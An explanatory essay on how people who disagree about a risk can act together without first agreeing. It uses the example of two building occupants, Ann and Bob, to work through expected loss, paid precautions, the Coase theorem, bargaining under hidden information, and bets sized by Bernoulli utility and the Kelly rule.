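# Settling Disagreements about Risk with Bets and Paid Precautions

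## What is at issue when two people disagree about a risk?

People who share a danger often disagree about how large it is, but they can act without agreeing. The more worried party can pay for a precaution, a step that lowers the probability or size of a harm. Or the two can bet, agreeing that one will pay the other if a stated event happens and be paid if it does not. Both parties can accept either arrangement, each judging by their own estimate of the risk. The theory of such deals comes from economics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

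In a simple example, Ann wants to run a process in a building she shares with Bob. An accident would cost each of them $1,000,000. Ann puts its probability at 0.1%, and Bob puts it at 3%. A $10,000 safeguard would remove the risk, but Ann will not buy it just to protect herself.

Here Ann is the optimist and Bob the pessimist, but neither word implies a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk uses "pessimistic" more strictly, for someone who gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible assignment would. Ann and Bob disagree about what the most plausible assignment is for this building. The entry also distinguishes pessimism, which concerns belief, from cautiousness, which concerns choice. Bob might share Ann's 0.1% estimate and still want the safeguard because he hates to gamble.

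### Expected loss

The word "risk" itself causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings, among them the unwanted event, the cause of the event, and the probability of the event. In many disciplines the standard meaning is now the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by some measure of its severity. That usage entered risk analysis in 1975 with a study of nuclear reactor safety.

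The expected loss is $1,000 by Ann's estimate (0.1% of $1,000,000) and $30,000 by Bob's (3%). The safeguard costs $10,000, so Ann is right not to buy it by her own figures, and Bob would be right to want it by his. Anyone with $1,000,000 to lose who considers only her own expected loss should buy the safeguard if she puts the probability above 1%, but not if she puts it below.

### Degrees of belief

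In decision theory, figures like Ann's 0.1% and Bob's 3% usually stand for degrees of belief, meaning how confident each person is that the event will happen. They are not frequencies, since nobody has run the process in a thousand identical buildings and counted the fires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that one may instead read probabilities as objective chances, or as the confidence that the evidence warrants.

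In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied a person's degree of belief to something observable, the odds at which she would bet. In the usual form, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, she pays *qS* for a ticket that returns a stake *S* if the event happens and nothing if it does not. She therefore either gains *S − qS* or loses *qS*. If *q*, her betting quotient, equals her degree of belief, the ticket's expected value to her is *q(S − qS) − (1 − q)qS = 0*, and she should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. For a ticket that pays $100 after an accident, Bob's fair price is $3 and Ann's is 10 cents.

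This way of measuring belief also gives a test of consistency. Suppose Bob gave an accident a 3% chance and no accident a 98% chance. He would think $3 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is an accident, and $98 a fair price for one that pays $100 if there isn't. He would therefore pay $101 for the pair, which returns exactly $100 either way, and lose $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book. De Finetti called beliefs that allow one "incoherent". By the Dutch book theorem, any betting quotients that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book.

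But the test does not help resolve their disagreement, because Bob's 3% and 97% are coherent and so are Ann's 0.1% and 99.9%. Showing that one of them is wrong requires evidence about the process.

People's bets also don't always match their beliefs. A person can refuse to bet, or have reasons to accept odds that don't reflect her confidence. If Ann declines a bet with Bob at odds she ought to find generous, she may be hiding a doubt about her 0.1% estimate, or she may simply dislike betting.

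### Why a sure cost can beat a fair gamble

Expected loss gives every dollar the same weight. The classic objection comes from Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man should sell it for 9,000 and a rich man should buy it at that price. The prizes are the same for both men, so the difference must be in how much the money benefits each of them. Bernoulli called this benefit utility and proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which means that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth.

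An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the utility, rather than the monetary value, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A person following this rule chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose someone owns $1,250,000 and faces a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 of it. Her expected loss is $10,000. But if her utility follows Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, her position is only as good as having about $1,230,000 for certain, so she should be willing to pay almost $20,000 to remove the risk. She should pay more than the expected loss because an accident would take money she badly needs as well as money she would hardly miss. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a small, certain loss to a gamble with the same expected loss.

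Risk aversion alone can make a deal worthwhile for two people who agree about the odds, if one is poorer than the other. In Bernoulli's example, Caius, a St Petersburg merchant, has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred usually sink on that route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, and the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculated that Caius should still insure if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and that the insurer should accept if he owns more than about 14,243.

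Ann's refusal to buy the safeguard, by contrast, comes from her probability and hardly at all from her taste for gambling. Given Bernoulli's curve and her own probability of 0.1%, she would buy it only if an accident would leave her with a total of about $43 or less. Bernoulli also observed that when a fortune is very large compared with the sums at stake, the curve is nearly a straight line and expected money is a good enough guide. Assuming that Ann and Bob are both rich in this sense simplifies matters.

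His theory does not account for all caution. Collins, in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, describes an experiment by Barberis and colleagues (2006), who offered people an even chance to win $550 or lose $500. Of the private bank clients who took part, whose median wealth was above $10 million, 71% turned the bet down. On the logarithmic curve, a person with $10 million should value the bet at only about one cent less than its average gain of $25, and so should take it. Something else caused those refusals, and it may also explain why a confident optimist will not bet money on her view.

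Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it, along with infinite or unbounded values, incomparable goods, and imprecise probabilities.

### Three disputes that look alike

Suppose Ann values protection from the accident at $1,000 and Bob values it at $30,000. We cannot tell from these values alone what they disagree about, because at least three different disagreements could produce them.

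| Subject of the dispute | Ann's sum | Bob's sum |
|---|---|---|
| The probability | 0.1% of $1,000,000 = $1,000 | 3% of $1,000,000 = $30,000 |
| How bad the accident would be | 0.1% of $1,000,000 = $1,000 | 0.1% of $30,000,000 = $30,000 |
| Whose loss counts | 0.1% of her own $1,000,000 = $1,000 | 0.1% of $1,000,000 for each of thirty occupants = $30,000 |

In this example, Ann and Bob disagree about the probability. Both accept that each would lose $1,000,000. Even if Ann counted Bob's loss as well as her own, her expected loss would rise only to $2,000, far below the price of the safeguard.

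When Ann and Bob disagree about how bad an outcome would be, they may disagree about a fact, such as the size of the repair bill, or they may expect the same damage and mind it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's umbrella example shows how the second kind of difference can affect a decision. The chance of rain is 60%. One walker assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so she takes it. Another walker agrees about the chance of rain and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but assigns them utilities of 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so he leaves it.

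More serious cases have the same structure. Some people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, even though the first option has twice the expected deaths. They think one large disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who counts every death equally will disagree, and no forecast will resolve that disagreement.

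Whose loss counts is a moral question. Expected utility theory doesn't settle it, because the theory allows preferences to be selfish or generous and offers no agreed way to compare a loss to Ann with a loss to Bob. Many people also care how a danger is spread and whether those exposed to it have accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a 90% chance of death for one person with a 1% chance for each of a hundred people. Counting expected deaths favours the first, 0.9 against 1, but a person with a sense of fairness may well object to it. The entry suggests that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk by others, which must often give way if people are to live together. On that view, Bob has a complaint against Ann even if her figure of 0.1% is correct.

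People can bet on the probability of a harm and on the factual part of its severity, such as the size of the repair bill, because an event or a number will eventually decide who wins the bet. No event decides whether fifty deaths at once are worse than fifty deaths apart, or how much Ann owes Bob. The economist Robin Hanson based a scheme of government on this division between facts and values. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators in betting markets say which policies will raise it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a mixture of a system that gathers values and one that gathers information, and said he would replace only the second.

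Estimates and values are harder to separate in practice. Critics have often accused risk assessors of slipping values into their estimates, making too much danger look acceptable. If Ann says 0.1% partly because she wants to get on with her work, a bet will at least make that expensive for her, though it will not make her care more about Bob.

### What to do, and who is right

Ann and Bob have to answer the practical question of whether the process should run without the safeguard, and the factual question of whether 0.1% or 3% is nearer the truth. Often they don't need to answer the factual question first, though people tend to assume that they must.

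Answering the practical question takes much less precision. If the only losses that matter are Ann's and Bob's, and both count equally, the safeguard is worth its price whenever the probability is above 0.5%. Someone who is sure it is above 0.5% doesn't need to know whether it is 1% or 3%. The standards of proof differ too. Scientists demand strong evidence before accepting that a danger exists, because they want to keep false claims out of the textbooks. An airline that finds an inconclusive sign of an engine defect delays the flight anyway, because a needless delay does much less harm than a crash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it would be "a strange coincidence" if the two kinds of decision always called for the same evidence.

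The factual question may stay open for a very long time. Suppose Ann runs the process once without an accident. She gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and Bob gave it 97%, so it is only about 1.03 times as likely on her view as on his. If these figures apply to each run and the runs are independent, it takes 79 runs in a row without an accident for the evidence to favour Ann by ten to one. An accident on the first run would favour Bob by thirty to one, but that evidence would come too late to save the building.

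This slowness is the problem with the most obvious approach, arguing until beliefs converge. Argument takes few resources and sometimes works, particularly when one party knows something the other doesn't. But it leaves the practical question open until the factual one is settled, and in the meantime one party gets their way by default. Either Ann runs the process and Bob bears a risk he has not accepted, or she puts up with a delay because of a danger she does not believe in.

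They could instead let an authority decide, such as a landlord, a court or a regulator. A ruling settles what to do without anyone changing his mind. It also avoids the deadlock that would follow if everyone exposed to a risk had a veto. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, any resident could then stop anyone else from driving a car through town. The authority may even be able to act before a danger is proven, because the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, permits measures against dangers that are scientifically reasonable to suspect. But the authority still needs a probability for the harm and has to decide whose losses count. It also takes on the ethical problems that Shrader-Frechette (1998) discusses in *Risk*: who should define a risk, who should evaluate it and when a society may impose it.

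The remaining two ways make use of the disagreement. One is for Bob to pay for all or part of the safeguard. By his own estimate, he would spend at most $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000, and Ann can agree to the installation without conceding anything about the probability. They can bargain over how much he should pay and whether he should have to pay at all. The payment settles whether to install the safeguard, but it may remove any chance of settling how great the risk was, because a process that can no longer cause an accident will produce no evidence about how dangerous it used to be.

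Ann and Bob can also bet, at odds between her estimate and his. The loser pays the winner, which gives each of them a reason to state an honest number beforehand. The bet doesn't change the chance of an accident unless the prospect of paying makes Ann more careful. Both methods require Ann and Bob to describe the accident well enough to write it into an agreement. They can easily do this for a fire, but they can't do it for a danger that neither of them has thought of.

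## When will one side pay the other to take a precaution?

The safeguard costs $10,000 and is worth only $1,000 to Ann, so she comes out ahead by installing it if Bob pays her more than $9,000. Bob expects it to save him $30,000, so he comes out ahead if he pays less than that. The prices between $9,000 and $30,000 are their bargaining range, the set of prices that both prefer to having no deal.

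Ann and Bob bargain over the price within the range set by their estimates. At $19,500, each expects to gain $10,500. If Bob pays only the supplier's bill, he expects to gain $20,000 and Ann expects to gain $1,000.

In general, suppose a safeguard costs *C* and removes the risk entirely. Ann puts the probability of an accident at *p* and would lose *L*, while Bob puts it at *q* and would lose *M*. Ann accepts a payment *t* if *t > C − pL*, and Bob offers it if *t < qM*. A price can suit both only if *pL + qM > C*. If the safeguard merely lowers the risk, *p* and *q* are the reductions in probability that each expects. If Bob thinks the device would only lower his 3% to 2%, the most he would pay falls to $10,000.

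### Who has to pay

So far Ann has been free to run the process as she likes. Suppose instead that the lease requires Bob's consent, and that the process is worth far more to her than any of these sums. Bob would want at least $30,000 to accept the danger, while the safeguard costs Ann $9,000 after her own expected saving, so she pays for the safeguard. Bob may also try to charge her for his consent. Ann installs the safeguard under either rule, and the rule determines only who pays for it.

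In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) made this argument about harms between neighbours in general. At the time, most economists wanted to make a factory owner pay for the damage his smoke did, tax him, or keep him out of residential districts. Coase objected that stopping the smoke harms the factory owner, just as the smoke harms his neighbours, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

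Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, at $1 a ton. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, and the rancher loses that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3 above its other costs, so the herd is the same size whatever the law.

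Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It requires clear rights, because nobody can buy or sell a right until everyone knows who holds it, and bargaining that costs nothing. Coase himself called the second condition very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this cost Ann and Bob $25,000, more than the $21,000 they expect to gain between them, they would not make the deal, and Ann would run the process without the safeguard. A rule forbidding her to do so would then change the outcome.

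The outcome also depends on how much money Bob has. If he has only $5,000 to spare, he cannot buy the safeguard from Ann, but if he had the right to refuse consent, he would get it free. Medema (2016) notes that objections about income led later commentators to say that the outcome is the same under either rule "income effects aside".

Economists have argued about the theorem ever since. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes the ambiguity that still surrounds it and works out a version that is valid as economic logic. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), who describe their review as the first of the evidence from actual environmental problems, found that textbooks disagree about the theorem's practical value. Several stress how restrictive the assumptions are, while three present assigning property rights and then letting the parties bargain as a workable policy.

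Coase's rancher and farmer also agree on how much three steers eat. Most economic work on accident law similarly assumes that everyone knows the true probability of injury. Franzoni dropped that assumption in *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree*, which compares two legal rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if she took too little care, but under strict liability she pays however careful she was. Franzoni finds that negligence is the better rule when injurers always think harm is more likely than their victims do. When victims are more worried, as Bob is, strict liability with damages larger than the loss is better.

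Ordinary damages may be too low to prompt a precaution, as Ann's case illustrates. Even if she had to pay Bob his full $1,000,000 after an accident, she would not buy the safeguard, because by her own estimate it would save her only $2,000. Damages would have to exceed $9,000,000 before she bought it. *Efficient liability law* adds that such disagreements are especially likely over new and untested technologies, where the evidence cannot yet show who is right.

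### A safeguard that costs $40,000

If the safeguard instead costs $40,000, no deal is possible. Ann would put in at most $1,000 and Bob at most $30,000, which leaves them $9,000 short, even though Bob estimates that the safeguard would save the two of them $60,000.

The missing money is the $30,000 that Bob thinks the safeguard would save Ann. The loss would be hers, though, and she values her protection at $1,000. In any bargain between self-interested people, each person applies their own probability estimate only to their own loss. Because Ann and Bob have the same amount at stake, they buy safeguards as if they had agreed on a probability of 1.55%, the average of their two estimates.

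If the stakes differ, the person with more to lose has more influence. Suppose Bob kept only $100,000 worth of goods in the building. His 3% would then be worth $3,000, and nobody would buy even the original $10,000 safeguard. An engineer with nothing in the building to lose wouldn't buy it either, even if she knew more about the process than anyone else. A pessimist who cares about other people's losses would pay more. If Bob had his original stake and minded Ann's loss as much as his own, he would pay up to $60,000, and Ann would gladly accept the money for the device, even though she thinks it is a waste.

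Even if the rights were reversed and Ann needed Bob's consent, she would not install the $40,000 safeguard. She would rather pay him between $30,000 and $39,000 to accept the danger. By their own estimates, Ann and Bob have no gain left to share, so neither has made a bargaining mistake. They would have to trade something else, such as a promise from Ann to cover Bob's loss.

### Exchanging precautions instead of money

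People can also trade one precaution for another. Linch Zhang proposed a trade of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Epistemic Trade* (2021), a post he called a proof sketch. In Zhang's example, Alice believes that people mostly catch the virus from the air and that a good mask is the best protection. Her acquaintance believes that they mostly catch it from surfaces and should wash their hands. Alice finds masks so unpleasant that she manages to wear one in only about 70% of the situations she considers dangerous, but she doesn't mind washing her hands. Her acquaintance doesn't mind masks but finds it hard to keep washing his hands. Zhang claims that both will be better off if each acts on the other's model, so that Alice washes her hands and her acquaintance wears a mask.

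Zhang assumes that the two sides are epistemic peers, meaning that neither has reason to think the other less likely to be right. They want the same thing about equally, disagree about what causes it, and find different precautions burdensome. Talking has not resolved their disagreement, but each can follow the other's plan without much difficulty. Zhang argues that under these conditions, a swap is less of a burden for both and, on average, protects them at least as well.

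Suppose each model has an even chance of being right and following the right precaution fully removes the risk. Alice's mask, worn 70% of the time, then removes 35% of her risk on average, while careful handwashing removes 50%. But if she remains certain that the virus is in the air, she will think she has traded 70% protection for none. The swap appeals to her only if she already gives substantial weight to her acquaintance's view. Ann and Bob, however, each gain from their deal by their own estimates, without having to revise them.

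It is also unclear what Alice gains from the trade. The two live far apart and care only about their own health, so his mask doesn't protect her, and she could start washing her hands without asking him. Zhang argues that if everyone felt free to adopt whichever model was easiest to follow, they would all drift towards the least demanding one and run more risk, and that a peer's willingness to swap shows the change isn't just an excuse. He had no proof of this and put his confidence in the central idea at about 60%. A commenter suggested that each person should instead give each model a 50% chance and choose accordingly, which leads to the same behaviour without any trade.

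The idea works better if the two share a flat, because his mask then protects Alice from the danger she believes in, and her handwashing protects him from the danger he believes in. Each does something that they find easy and the other considers valuable.

Shared aims do not make such cooperation automatic. The LessWrong user MBlume showed why in a thought experiment on that forum, *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009). Two doctors face an epidemic. One is more than 99% sure that it is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. In separate rooms, the first must choose between 5,000 units of malaria medicine and 10,000 units of bird-flu medicine, while the second chooses between 5,000 units of bird-flu medicine and 10,000 of malaria medicine. If the disease is malaria, the village gets this many useful units:

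| | Colleague takes 5,000 for bird flu | Colleague takes 10,000 for malaria |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor takes 5,000 for malaria | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| First doctor takes 10,000 for bird flu | 0 | 10,000 |

The first doctor expects to save more people by taking the malaria medicine, whatever his colleague does. His colleague reasons the same way about bird flu. As a result, the village gets 5,000 useful units. If each doctor had taken the medicine he thought worthless, it would have had 10,000, whichever disease it was. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two people with conflicting interests each do what is best for themselves and so make both worse off. The doctors also end up with a worse result by both their standards, even though they want exactly the same thing.

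MBlume preferred that the doctors share their evidence. If they could agree on odds better than two to one for either disease, they should take all 15,000 units of the medicine for it, and otherwise 10,000 of each. Failing that, they should still cooperate. One commenter said he would talk his colleague into cooperating and then take the malaria medicine himself, since his colleague's choice would not depend on his own. He worked out that he would keep his word if the choice came up three times, because three rounds of 10,000 beat one round of 15,000 followed by two of 5,000. The doctors therefore need either a binding promise or a continuing relationship.

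Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a related reason for refusing to change one's estimate first. Suppose two people make decisions by averaging their beliefs. One thinks there are 180 countries in the world and the other thinks there are 210, while the US State Department's figure is 195. If the second person moves to 195 and the first doesn't move, their average drops from 195 to 187.5. Someone who is willing to listen may therefore do better to keep their original estimate until the other person moves too.

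### When neither knows the other's limit

Ann and Bob can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Neither can see the other's estimate, and both gain by misstating their own. Bob would like Ann to think that he can barely justify paying $10,000, and Ann would like Bob to think that $29,000 is the least she would accept.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no method of bargaining fully solves this problem. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them, but know only the range from which the other's value comes. If the two ranges overlap and every value in them is possible, no set of rules can give both sides reason to be honest, ensure that neither expects to lose by taking part, and bring about every worthwhile trade, unless an outsider puts in money. A buyer who values the object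 highly can pretend to value it less, so the rules must reward his honesty with at least as much as he would gain by pretending. The seller needs a similar reward, and on average the two rewards add up to more than the trade is worth.

Suppose Ann and Bob each think the other's limit is equally likely to be any figure from nothing to $40,000. They both write down a price, and if Bob's is higher, they settle halfway between the two prices. Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how people should play this game, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other method does better on average in such a case. Ann should ask for two thirds of her true limit plus $10,000, which is $16,000. Bob should offer two thirds of his plus about $3,333, which is $23,333, so they settle at about $19,667. But if the safeguard were worth only $18,000 to Bob, he would offer $15,333, which is less than Ann's price,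 and they would miss a deal worth $9,000 because neither wrote down their true limit.

Under these rules they trade only when the payer's limit exceeds the other side's by at least $10,000. The deals they miss are the least valuable, so they still capture about 84% of the possible gain on average. To make every worthwhile deal go through, a landlord would have to contribute at least $6,667 on average.

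Ann and Bob have an easier problem than this, because the supplier's price is public. Whatever Ann believes about the danger, she loses nothing if Bob pays the whole $10,000, as long as the safeguard doesn't slow her work or cause other trouble that he can't see. Anyone who values the safeguard at more than $10,000 can therefore get it by paying for it. Hidden estimates cause problems when Bob needs Ann to share the cost or tries to make her do so.

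A fixed price can work in other cases. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either nothing or $3 to the buyer. An offer to trade at $2 if both are willing then produces every worthwhile trade, but it no longer does once the values in between are possible. The impossibility also depends on how people feel about money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if a change in wealth affects their choices enough.

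### When many people are worried

Suppose the building has thirty tenants besides Ann, each with $100,000 at stake and each as worried as Bob. The $40,000 safeguard is worth $3,000 to each of them, or $90,000 in all. If each paid $1,400, Ann would receive $42,000 and install it, and every tenant would expect to gain $1,600. But a tenant who thinks the others will pay does better by keeping his $1,400, because the safeguard will protect him anyway. If enough tenants reason this way, Ann won't receive enough to install the safeguard, and nobody will be protected.

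The tenants could agree that nobody pays unless everybody does. A worried tenant then has reason to sign, because the deal fails if he refuses. But a tenant who shares Ann's 0.1% estimate values the safeguard at $100 and will refuse, and a worried tenant can pretend to be just as unconcerned, hoping that the others will cover his share. If the tenants require only that the pledges add up to Ann's price, one optimist can't block the deal, but each tenant can again hope that the others will pledge enough.

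Coase expected bargaining to break down when many people were involved. One of his remedies was to put everything under a single owner, who could give orders instead of bargaining. A landlord whose rents fell when tenants felt unsafe would take all thirty of them into account. Coase thought government regulation might do better where single ownership would be too unwieldy, as with smoke over a city, but he warned that regulators are fallible and open to political pressure. He added that sometimes every remedy costs more than the harm.

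In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) argue that Coase's approach falters when people are uncertain and disagree. They propose a way to keep the flexibility of payments without the bargaining. Each payment depends on the gap between what a party does and what the average party does, and on a price tied to a result everyone can observe. Nobody has to reveal his private beliefs, which avoids the difficulty Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, but the scheme requires a measurable result and an authority that can make everyone take part.

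### Threats made in order to be paid off

If Bob pays people to make dangerous things safer, he gives them a reason to start dangerous things. Ann might plan a process that she has no use for and then offer to make it safe for $25,000. Coase saw that the rancher in his example might likewise enlarge the herd to get money from the farmer. But the farmer would never pay more than $9 a year, the cost of a fence, and would pay that much only if he believed that the rancher would otherwise keep four or more steers. The same limits protect Bob. If he could move out for $12,000, he would not pay Ann $25,000, and he would pay her nothing if he did not believe that she would go ahead with the process.

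Coase added that such manoeuvres come before the bargain and do not change the size of the herd in the long run. That answers the economic question that interested him, but the farmer is still poorer. His point about the long run is also less reassuring when the threat is a risk of fire, because the building may burn down while Ann is proving that she is serious.

A subtler trick is to pretend to be optimistic. If Ann privately agreed with Bob's 3%, the safeguard would be worth $30,000 to her and she would buy it herself. By claiming to believe 0.1%, she may get Bob to pay for it. Bob could test her by offering a bet at the odds she claims to believe. He can also refuse to pay to make anything safe unless it was already running or would clearly have earned Ann money without his payment.

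Giving Bob the right to refuse would remove Ann's threat but give Bob one of his own, since he could exaggerate his fears and demand a share of her profits. Coase's farmer can do something similar when the law makes the rancher liable. He plants a strip of land that costs $11 to farm and yields $10 worth of crops, knowing the cattle will trample all of it. The rancher must pay him $10 in damages, so the farmer loses only $1, and the rancher will pay him something to stop. The rule determines which party can make threats, so it makes sense to favour the one who would find it harder to invent a grievance.

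### Precautions that nobody can check

Paying an optimist to take a precaution is awkward because she may not do it properly. Once Ann has Bob's money, she can save $10,000 by not installing the safeguard, and she estimates that this adds only $1,000 to her expected losses. Even if she means to keep her word, she may do the job badly. Zhang notes that people tend to be worse at acting on a model they don't believe, because they have thought less about what it requires. If no accident happens, Bob will learn very little from that about whether she did the work properly.

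The simplest remedy is for Bob to pay the supplier directly for something he can see, such as a steel door, instead of a promise to be careful. If only Ann's conduct matters, he can inspect it. Cheating gains her $9,000, so if he checks one time in ten, he can deter her only if she would lose more than $90,000 when caught. She may not have $90,000, which is one reason to require a deposit in advance. Inspections also reduce the gain from the deal, and if they cost more than $21,000, no gain is left to share.

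Tomasik considers an extreme version, in which rival groups spread across galaxies make agreements but cannot tell whether distant regions keep them. Inspectors would be little use if the locals could destroy them. He thinks it might work better if every region contained members of each group who were strong enough to restrain the others. Similarly, Bob could ask for one of his employees to work on the process in Ann's building, instead of visiting it once a year.

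### When both sides expect to win

In a lawsuit, disagreement about who will win can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. The plaintiff expects to be awarded $70,000 on average and spend $10,000 on the trial, so she won't settle for less than $60,000. The defendant expects to pay $30,000 on average plus his $10,000 in costs, so he won't offer more than $40,000. They go to trial and spend a total of $20,000, although both know that their estimates can't both be right, because the two chances add up to 140%.

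If they agreed that the plaintiff had an even chance of winning, any settlement between $40,000 and $60,000 would suit them both. Some settlement will suit both sides as long as the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chances, multiplied by the sum at stake, is smaller than their combined costs. Here the gap is 40 percentage points, worth $40,000, and the combined costs are only $20,000, so no settlement would suit them both.

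A deal depends on how each side views the fallback, meaning what will happen if they don't make one. Bob will pay for the safeguard because he thinks the fallback is dreadful, whereas both litigants think theirs is good. Ann's optimism makes a deal less likely, as a litigant's does. If she shared Bob's estimate of 3%, the two of them would together pay up to $60,000 for a safeguard, but with her estimate of 0.1% they would pay at most $31,000.

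If rights are unclear, contrary to Coase's condition, both sides' optimism about winning in court can prevent even the original $10,000 deal. Suppose that the lease is ambiguous. Ann is 90% sure that a court would let her run the process without the safeguards, and Bob is 90% sure that it would make her install them at her own expense. Leaving legal costs aside, Ann now wants at least $8,100, because she sees a 10% chance of having to install them without being paid. Bob will pay at most $3,000, because he expects to get them free. They have no reason to settle unless going to court would cost them more than $5,100 between them.

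Tomasik lists the same problem among the possible reasons why rivals fight instead of dividing the prize according to their chances of winning. He quotes Toby Ord's 2008 suggestion that charities campaigning on opposite sides of an issue should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this, and he suspects that each side may overrate what its own dollars achieve.

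It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether optimism is the cause, because attitudes to risk also affect bargaining. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson gives the example of a person who has an even chance of getting $100 or $200 if the two sides don't reach a deal. A risk-neutral person will hold out for at least $150. A moderately risk-averse person will accept as little as $146, but will also hold out for $150 if he thinks his chance of getting $200 is 54%.

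Dickinson therefore measured both in an experiment. Sixty-three pairs of people bargained anonymously over about $2 a round for fifteen rounds. In five of the rounds, a pair that failed to agree got nothing. In the other ten, a random draw divided the money if they failed to agree, with an even split on average. Before each of those rounds, Dickinson asked both bargainers what they expected the average draw to be, with a small reward for accuracy. They had seen a hundred sample draws, but they still tended to expect results that favoured their own side. The two sides' average expectations were about 18 cents apart when the draws varied little and 35 cents apart when they varied widely.

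Pairs failed to agree in 18% of rounds when failure left them with nothing, compared with 57.7% when it led to a narrow random draw and 61% when it led to a wide one. Much of the increase must come from the lower cost of failing, since a random draw destroyed no money and even slight optimism was enough to eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. Comparing pairs gives better evidence of optimism's effect. Pairs with more optimistic expectations were significantly more likely to end in dispute, while their measured attitudes to risk had no significant effect. The draws were worth only a dollar or two, however, and people may judge a lawsuit or a fire more carefully.

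Earlier writers had advised making arbitration unpredictable so that nervous parties would settle to avoid it. Dickinson concluded instead that reducing uncertainty about the fallback should produce more settlements, because uncertainty lets people be optimistic about it. It would therefore help Ann and Bob to find out what the lease allows before they start to haggle.

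## What does a bet on the risk settle?

Ann's optimism makes it harder for her and Bob to agree on a safeguard but makes a bet easier to arrange. Suppose she promises to pay him $100,000 if her process causes an accident, and he promises to pay her $1,000 if it doesn't. Ann thinks she has a 99.9% chance of receiving $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of paying $100,000, so she expects to gain $999 − $100 = $899. Bob thinks he has a 3% chance of receiving $100,000 and a 97% chance of paying $1,000, so he expects to gain $3,000 − $970 = $2,030.

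### Odds and stakes

The two sums are the stakes, and their ratio, 100 to 1, gives the odds. The implied probability of a bet is the probability at which neither side expects to gain. If Ann stakes *A* and Bob stakes *B*, it is *B/(A + B)*, which here is $1,000 divided by $101,000, or about 0.99%. Anyone who thinks an accident is more likely than that should prefer Bob's side of the bet, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should prefer Ann's. If Ann keeps her stake at $100,000, both expect to gain if Bob stakes between about $100, which corresponds to her 0.1%, and $3,093, which corresponds to his 3%.

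Their expected gains add up to $2,929, which is the 2.9-percentage-point gap between their estimates multiplied by the total stakes of $101,000. These gains grow in proportion to the stakes, without limit, so people who cared only about expected money should bet everything they could raise. The safeguard, by contrast, can never be worth more to them than the $31,000 they expect it to save.

People who can be ruined are more careful. In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that he can make repeatedly. To make his wealth grow as fast as possible, he should stake the same fraction of it each time, as the investment firm Elm Wealth describes the rule. The fraction depends on the odds and the probability, and it also maximises his expected utility on Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. Someone with $1,250,000 who shared Bob's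 estimate but owned nothing in the building should stake about $25,000 at 100 to 1. Someone equally rich who shared Ann's estimate should stake about 90% of his money.

Ann herself should stake much less. If she owns $1,250,000, an accident would take $1,000,000 of it, and she would have to pay Bob out of the remaining $250,000. On Bernoulli's curve, her best stake at 100 to 1 is about $125,000. For Bob the bet works as insurance, because it pays him when he has lost most of what he owns. If he is as rich as she is, he would like to stake about $35,000 to win $3.5 million.

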